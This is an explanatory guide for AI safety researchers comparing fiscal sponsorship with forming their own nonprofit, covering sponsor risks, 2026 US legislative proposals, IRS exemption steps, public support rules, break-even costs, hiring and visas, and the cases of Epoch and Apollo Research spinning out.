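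Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a California sponsor, collapsed in 2025. A collapse is more dangerous for projects than a planned closure because their money may be gone. A sponsor must spend a restricted grant on the project it was given for, but sponsors often keep many projects' money in the same bank account. If a sponsor has used restricted grants to pay its own bills, a project's budget can show $80,000 that the sponsor no longer has. The project's leader may not find out until the sponsor stops paying invoices.

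Trouble can spread between projects even when their sponsor is solvent, as the case of Effective Ventures shows. The two charities that returned their 2022 FTX money housed CEA, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and other organizations. The estate's claims were against the charities because their projects were not separate legal entities. A project that had taken no FTX money still shared a legal entity with projects that had. In late 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would spin out its projects as independent organizations.

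A lawsuit over one project's security research could similarly tie up a Model A sponsor's money and attention. The sponsor also risks its tax exemption if it lets a project spend money on noncharitable purposes, so it has good reason to be cautious about travel, contracts and hiring. Model C reduces the researcher's exposure because money the sponsor has already paid her is hers, though any unpaid installments are still at risk.

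### Terms to settle before signing

Most disputes between projects and sponsors go back to something the agreement left out, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What to Check in a Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Before You Sign* (2026). Before signing, a researcher should look for these terms:

- The sponsor keeps a separate account of the project's money, preferably in cash it doesn't use for its own operations, and reports the balance at least monthly.
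- The agreement states whether the fee applies to all revenue or only to donations, whether government money costs more, and whether there are setup or card-processing charges.
- The sponsor pays approved bills and answers requests to apply for grants within a fixed number of days.
- Either side can end the arrangement with notice, and the sponsor must transfer the remaining money to another suitable charity by a set date, without a second fee.
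- The researcher keeps what she brought with her, and the project's code, data, name and web domain move with it when it leaves.
- The agreement specifies who pays for legal claims and what the sponsor's insurance covers.
- The sponsor must warn projects promptly if it can't meet its obligations or plans to close.

She should also read the sponsor's latest audited accounts and its Form 990, the public annual return that larger US charities file. A sponsor with almost no unrestricted reserves has little except its projects' money to cover its own expenses.

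None of these terms can recover money that a bankrupt sponsor has already spent. A researcher can limit the possible loss by asking the funder to pay $25,000 a quarter instead of $100,000 at the start. An employee whose visa depends on the sponsor should also find out early which other employer could sponsor the visa.

### The US proposals of 2026

On April 23, 2026, the Treasury announced that the IRS would revise Form 990 to collect clearer information on government grants, government contracts and fiscal sponsorship. EY's *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency* (2026) notes that the announcement did not list the new questions, and proposed regulations were still to come. Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) reports that the Treasury wants to know who runs each project, who controls its money and how the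 project uses it. The Treasury also described sponsorship as longstanding and lawful, so there is no sign that it wants to end the practice.

H.R. 9721, the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act, would go further by requiring a sponsor to report each arrangement's start date, activities and yearly funding. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9721* (2026) exempts individuals from the list of parties, so a Model C sponsor would not have to list a researcher, but would have to list her company if she used one. The sponsor would also have to name the "principal officer" who manages the arrangement on its behalf. Adler & Colvin interpret this as the person leading the project, which under Model A could be the researcher herself. The Treasury's interpretation of the phrase would therefore matter to a researcher who wants to keep her name out of public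 filings.

The bill would also tax "improper conduit arrangements", in which a charity collects money for a specific person or group that lacks tax exemption and fails to control how they use it. A charity that knowingly passed on $100,000 in this way would owe $20,000, and another $100,000 if it didn't correct the transfer in time. Correction means recovering as much of the money as possible, so the sponsor might demand it back from the researcher. Managers who knowingly agreed could owe up to $10,000 per transfer, and donors would lose their deductions.

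The conduit tax mainly concerns Model C, where money leaves the sponsor. A sponsor that reviews proposals, checks reports and can refuse payment should avoid the tax, although the bill leaves the Treasury to define "discretion and control". According to Nonprofit Law Blog, the reporting rules would cover Model A but probably not a properly run Model C arrangement. The drafters may have intended to cover Model C too, since the bill has a separate reporting line for money a sponsor transfers to someone else.

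The House Ways and Means Committee approved H.R. 9721 by 23 votes to 15 on July 22, 2026, according to its *Votes of the Committee* (2026). Nonprofit leaders have asked legislators to withdraw the bill and work with them on a clearer version. The bill was still a proposal in October, and its rules would apply only to tax years that begin after December 31, 2027. A related Senate bill, S. 5083, would require reporting on fiscal sponsorship and went to the Finance Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5083 (119th)*. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, but the Treasury can change Form 990 without a new law.

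The U.S. Senate's *SPONSOR Act* (2026), which Senator Ted Cruz introduced as S. 3942 in February 2026, would make fiscal sponsors civilly liable for a short list of activities: aiding international terrorism, using force, threats or physical obstruction to interfere with people's constitutional rights, and forcibly or physically blocking commerce. A sponsor could defend itself by showing due diligence and reasonable oversight. The bill went to the Finance Committee and has apparently stayed there.

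Ordinary AI safety research falls well outside that list, but blocking the entrance to an AI company in protest might fall within it. The bill's criminal provision is broader because it covers any criminal liability that arises from a sponsorship. A sponsor might become warier of security researchers who test companies' systems without permission, since that can break computer-crime laws.

For most research projects, the reporting proposals matter more than S. 3942. Sponsors would have to document each project in more detail and may need new records of approvals and oversight, according to EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026). Sponsors with many small projects would have the most to document for each dollar they receive, so they may raise their fees or set a minimum project size.

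## When is it worth forming a nonprofit?

A researcher with her own nonprofit pays no sponsor fee and needs no sponsor's approval, but she must do the paperwork the sponsor would have done and answer to a board. For one person with a $100,000 grant, this is usually a bad trade. Forming a nonprofit makes more sense once she has colleagues to employ and a budget of several hundred thousand dollars a year.

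### Setting one up

The researcher first files articles of incorporation with a state, usually the one where she works. The IRS requires the articles to limit the corporation to 501(c)(3) purposes and to leave its assets to a similar purpose if it closes.

She also needs directors. WorkStream Nonprofit, which sells help with these steps, recommends three in its guide *The phases of the nonprofit lifecycle*, and the founder can be one of them. The legal minimum varies by state, and New York requires three. California requires only one, but people the charity pays and their relatives can fill no more than 49% of the seats, so a salaried founder there needs at least two unpaid directors. WorkStream also tells founders that the first directors need to do little except sign documents, which is risky advice because directors have legal duties to the charity from their first day.

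The directors adopt bylaws, which set the rules for elections, votes and conflicts of interest. The corporation then gets a free employer identification number from the IRS and applies for 501(c)(3) status on one of two forms. The fees below come from the IRS's *How much is the user fee for an exemption application?*, and the processing times are IRS figures from early 2026.

| | Form 1023-EZ | Form 1023 |
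|---|---|---|
| Yearly receipts | Up to $50,000 | No limit |
| Total assets | Up to $250,000 | No limit |
| Fee | $275 | $600 |
| Time in which the IRS decides 80% of applications | 22 days, or 120 if it needs a further review | 191 days |

The $50,000 limit covers the past three years and the applicant's forecast for the next three. A researcher who expects a $100,000 grant therefore has to use the full form, even if she has not received any money yet. WorkStream puts the legal fees for it at $3,000 to $6,000 and the wait at 6 to 12 months.

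The longer estimate is more realistic than 191 days. Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn’t recognized name change?* (2026) reports that on January 26, 2026, the IRS had not assigned full applications filed after April 7, 2025, to a reviewer, so some applicants had waited almost 300 days for a review to begin. The IRS later moved the filing cutoff forward to September 8, 2025.

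An applicant can ask the IRS to expedite her application if she would otherwise lose a grant that the organization needs to keep operating. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, the request should name the funder, the amount and the date the money will go elsewhere. The IRS can refuse, and it does not expedite the short form.

If a nonprofit applies for tax exemption within 27 months after the end of the month it incorporated, the exemption normally goes back to the day it was formed. A corporation formed in January 2027 would have until the end of April 2029. If it applies later, the exemption usually starts on the application date. Backdating doesn't help if a funder wants to see the IRS letter before it pays, so some founders incorporate and use a fiscal sponsor while they wait. *Deciding Whether to Form a New Nonprofit or Use a Fiscal Sponsor* describes this option.

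### What the nonprofit has to do every year

The nonprofit must file an annual return, even while its application is pending. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* explains that the size of the return depends on the nonprofit's income. A nonprofit with income below $50,000 a year can file a short electronic notice. One with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file Form 990-EZ, and larger ones file the full Form 990. A nonprofit that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption.

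These returns are public and include pay. The 2024 return of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists the salaries of eleven named people.

A charity may have to register in up to 38 states before it asks for donations, according to A Well-Fed World's comparison of sponsorship and incorporation. WorkStream says a nonprofit must also register in each state where it employs someone, which usually takes two or three more filings, so a remote team of four people in four states has much more to file than a team of four in one office. States also require an independent audit once a charity passes a certain size, and WorkStream puts that threshold between $250,000 and $2 million. Audits often cost more than $10,000, according to A Well-Fed World.

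The nonprofit also has to run payroll and should insure itself and its directors. *How Much Does It Cost to Start a Nonprofit?*, by Inc Authority, which sells incorporation services, estimates that insurance costs $500 to $2,000 or more in the first year.

The board also has ongoing duties, including approving the budget and setting the founder's salary. She should leave the room while the directors set her salary, because the IRS can tax her on pay that exceeds what her work is worth. If they dismiss her, the nonprofit keeps the grant, the name and the code. She can choose directors she trusts, but she can't legally make herself impossible to remove while the organization remains a charity controlled by its board.

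### Passing the public support test

A nonprofit with a single funder risks becoming a private foundation. To stay a public charity, most research nonprofits must get at least a third of their support from the public, measured over five years. A gift from a person, company or private foundation counts as public only up to 2% of the nonprofit's total support. Money from a government or from another publicly supported charity normally counts in full.

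Suppose the researcher's nonprofit receives $100,000 a year for five years, or $500,000 in total. The 2% limit is then $10,000.

| Source of the $500,000 | Amount that counts as public | Public share |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $10,000 | 2% |
| One publicly supported charity | $500,000 | 100% |
| $340,000 from a foundation, $160,000 from a publicly supported charity | $170,000 | 34% |

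The nonprofit fails in the first case and passes in the other two, even though it has only one funder in the second. An organization with a public share between 10% and a third can still qualify if other facts support it, such as a representative board and serious efforts to raise money more widely. The nonprofit in the first case can't use this exception because its public share is only 2%.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, relies heavily on one funder. Its *Our funding* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient Giving accounts for about $47.8 million, or 96%, of those with published amounts. Epoch's public share would depend heavily on whether that money came from a private foundation or through a public charity.

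Grants from donor-advised funds have generally counted in full as public support, because the account belongs to a public charity. In 2017 the IRS considered treating them as gifts from the donor who recommended them, so a nonprofit that relies on them should check the current rule. Money that a donor earmarks for the nonprofit doesn't become public support by passing through another charity.

A new nonprofit has time to find other funders. The IRS treats it as a public charity for its first five years, whatever public support it actually receives, if it can reasonably expect to pass the public support test. If it fails the test after that, it becomes a private foundation, with strict limits on dealings with insiders and a tax on investment income. Other foundations must also monitor their grants to it more closely, which may discourage them from giving.

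### The break-even budget

A fiscal sponsor's fee grows with the project's income, while much of the cost of running a nonprofit is fixed. If the fixed cost is *F* dollars a year and the sponsor charges a share *r* of income, the two options cost the same when annual income is *F* ÷ *r*. With a fixed cost of $30,000 and a 7.5% fee, that is $30,000 ÷ 0.075 = $400,000.

The $30,000 is an assumption, and published estimates vary widely. Holdings' *How to start a nonprofit* estimates that a minimal nonprofit costs $2,000 to $5,000 a year to maintain. RallyUp's *How much does it cost to start a nonprofit* estimates $10,000 to $25,000 for a small organization's first year, including setup. Both companies sell services to nonprofits, and neither figure includes the founder's time.

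An $80,000 salary costs an employer $86,120 with payroll tax, or about $43 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, had saved Epoch hundreds of hours of operations work. If running her own nonprofit takes the researcher 200 more hours a year than dealing with a sponsor, that time is worth about $8,600 a year.

| Yearly cost of the nonprofit | Break-even at a 7.5% fee | Break-even at a 14% fee |
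|---|---|---|
| $5,000: minimal upkeep | $67,000 | $36,000 |
| $13,600: minimal upkeep and 200 hours | $181,000 | $97,000 |
| $25,000: RallyUp's higher estimate | $333,000 | $179,000 |
| $33,600: higher estimate and 200 hours | $448,000 | $240,000 |
| $43,600: the same with a $10,000 audit | $581,000 | $311,000 |

If a fiscal sponsor charges 7.5%, a researcher with $100,000 saves money by incorporating only if she keeps costs to the minimum and doesn't count her own time as an expense. Her salary would be about $88,200 if the nonprofit cost $5,000 to run, but only $69,700 if it cost $25,000.

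A bigger organization has bigger overheads, so the break-even point is probably higher than the formula suggests. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) shows that in 2024 the organization spent about $582,000 on accounting, lawyers, insurance, compliance, payroll administration and outside human resources services, just under 3% of its $20.4 million in expenses. It also spent $2.3 million on salaries for management and general work. Most of the cost of running an organization is staff time, which price lists for founders leave out.

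Apart Research, an AI safety organization with eight full-time staff, was well above the break-even range. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* gives a 12-month budget of $954,800, including $107,600 for indirect costs and fiscal sponsorship. Leaving a sponsor would have saved less than $107,600, because some of the indirect costs would have remained.

### Hiring people

Hiring is the best reason to stop relying on a personal grant. A grantee can pay a freelance designer or statistician as a contractor without much trouble. But a research assistant who works on the grantee's project, on her schedule and under her direction, is probably an employee, whatever the contract says. The IRS looks at how much control she has over the assistant's work, who bears the financial risk and how permanent the relationship is. Some states are stricter, such as California, which generally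 presumes that a worker is an employee unless he is free of the hirer's control, does work outside the hirer's usual business and has an independent trade.

An individual can legally employ an assistant, but must withhold tax, pay the employer's share of payroll tax and usually buy workers' compensation insurance. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide by a Rethink Priorities employee, warns that an employer who wrongly treats an employee as a contractor can owe back wages and fines.

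| Arrangement | Who employs the researcher | Who employs her assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal grant | Nobody | She does, or her company |
| Model A sponsorship | The sponsor | The sponsor |
| Model C sponsorship | Nobody, or her own entity | She does, or her own entity |
| Own nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |

A Model A sponsor can put the assistant on its payroll within weeks. It may also be able to hire abroad. Rethink Priorities set up a UK company in 2023 to employ people there. In countries where it has no entity, it uses an employer of record, a firm that employs someone locally on another organization's behalf. A new US nonprofit would have to arrange foreign employment itself.

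Payroll taxes and employee benefits add a lot to the cost of a team. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 accounts, they came to 22% of salaries across its US and UK staff. At that rate, an employee with an $80,000 salary costs about $98,000, and a researcher whose one-year budget covers only salaries will run out of money about two months early.

Visas are another reason to have an organization. The H-1B, the main US work visa for graduates in specialized jobs, requires an employer, so a foreign researcher can't get one with only a personal grant. Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1B places a year, usually in a lottery. Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, nonprofit research organizations and government research organizations are exempt from this cap and can apply at any time. Under a rule that took effect in January 2025, a nonprofit counts as a research organization if research is one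 of its fundamental activities. An AI safety institute has a good case for exemption, as does a sponsor that does its own research, but a charity that mainly runs courses or campaigns may not.

The exemption covers only the H-1B cap. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B petitions for workers outside the US. The order was to last a year unless extended, and research nonprofits were not automatically exempt. A small organization should ask an immigration lawyer what currently applies before it promises anyone a visa.

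### How Epoch and Apollo left their sponsor

Epoch started in April 2022 with Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Epoch reports that it soon had 13 people (nine full-time equivalents) and a $1.96 million grant. In 2024, its last full year with the sponsor, it raised $7 million, spent $3 million and hired ten people, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*. A 7.5% sponsorship fee on $7 million would be $525,000, enough to pay several operations staff.

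Epoch became an independent 501(c)(3) in early 2025. It ended the year with 21 full-time staff, after raising $10.3 million and spending $5 million. Epoch AI (2026) gives no detailed reasons for the move, but emphasizes that it now has its own four-person board and publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. An organization that sells research to AI companies and also reports on them benefits from controlling its own governance and disclosure rules.

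Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, took longer than planned to leave the same sponsor. It launched in 2023 with a team of eight and expected to spin out within 6 to 12 months. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for its startup costs. The Apollo Research AI Foundation, a separate US organization, gained nonprofit status only in the last quarter of 2024. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo said it planned to spin out the next quarter because it wanted autonomy, lower costs and governance suited to the organization.

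On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents. It reserved two future or existing board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission first.

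Both organizations had paid staff and millions of dollars before they left, so neither is a model for a researcher working alone. But *What we learned spinning out a project*, about Sentient Futures' separation from the charity Hive, describes long-term sponsorship as a burden for a small charity and warns that a project becomes harder to separate the longer it stays. A team that expects to grow should agree with its sponsor at the start on a budget or staff size at which they will begin planning the move.

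### Whether to start an organization, and what kind

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in 2023 that independent research was a temporary solution for a small group of people. He thought that most people with families or established careers would not accept the risk, and that many people work better in a team. He also said that AI safety organizations were rejecting a larger number of capable applicants than they could hire. Hobbhahn acknowledged that he was biased because he had just founded an organization.

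Like EA Funds' case for new organizations, this supports incorporating only for a team that will hire. Hobbhahn also suggested that two to five people try working together for about six months on independent funding, then disband if it goes badly. They can run this trial on personal grants or through a fiscal sponsor and incorporate afterward.

WorkStream's guide treats a separate nonprofit as the ideal and sponsorship as a temporary measure, and it suggests that people default to sponsorship because they don't know how to start a nonprofit on their own. That is probably true of some founders, but the guide also warns that many funders of new projects don't renew after the first year. A project on its first grant would do better to wait for a second before taking on yearly filings and a board. WorkStream has a commercial interest in both options, since it helps nonprofits set up and has announced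 its own sponsorship service. Panorama Global's *Fiscal Sponsorship vs. 501(c)(3)* offers a better test, which is whether founders have a clear organizational reason to incorporate beyond a wish for independence.

Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* questions whether to form a nonprofit at all. Companies can sell shares to investors and offer them to staff, and they learn quickly whether customers want what they make. A nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months between funding rounds, and then get feedback mainly from grantmakers. Nonprofits can charge for services, but they can't sell shares.

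Donations to a company aren't tax-deductible. Manifund calculates that a donor in the 37% tax bracket can give 59% more for the same personal cost when the gift is deductible (1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.59). Since 2026, a cap has limited the tax saving to 35%, which reduces the advantage to about 54%. Manifund argues that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth more. That chance gives an expected gain of 90% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9), and a chance of about 6% would match the deduction.

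For most independent researchers, it is probably far below 6%. A company needs paying customers, but anyone can read a published paper on deception in language models for free, including the AI companies that benefit most. If the researcher kept her results secret to sell them, other safety researchers couldn't check or build on them. Manifund itself lists research for publication among the work better suited to a nonprofit. It also advises watchdogs of AI companies not to take those companies' money, which rules out some of the most likely customers.

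A company's interests can diverge from its mission even when it has paying customers. At its launch, Apollo Research was considering a public benefit corporation but worried about the incentives. It wrote that full philanthropic or public funding would be ideal. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its stated public benefit against shareholders' interests, but Manifund concedes that the law does little to make them put the benefit first.

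A researcher who starts with a nonprofit can still form a company later if she finds customers, but she can't simply transfer the nonprofit's software to it. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to move, and the new company paid the nonprofit the appraised value.
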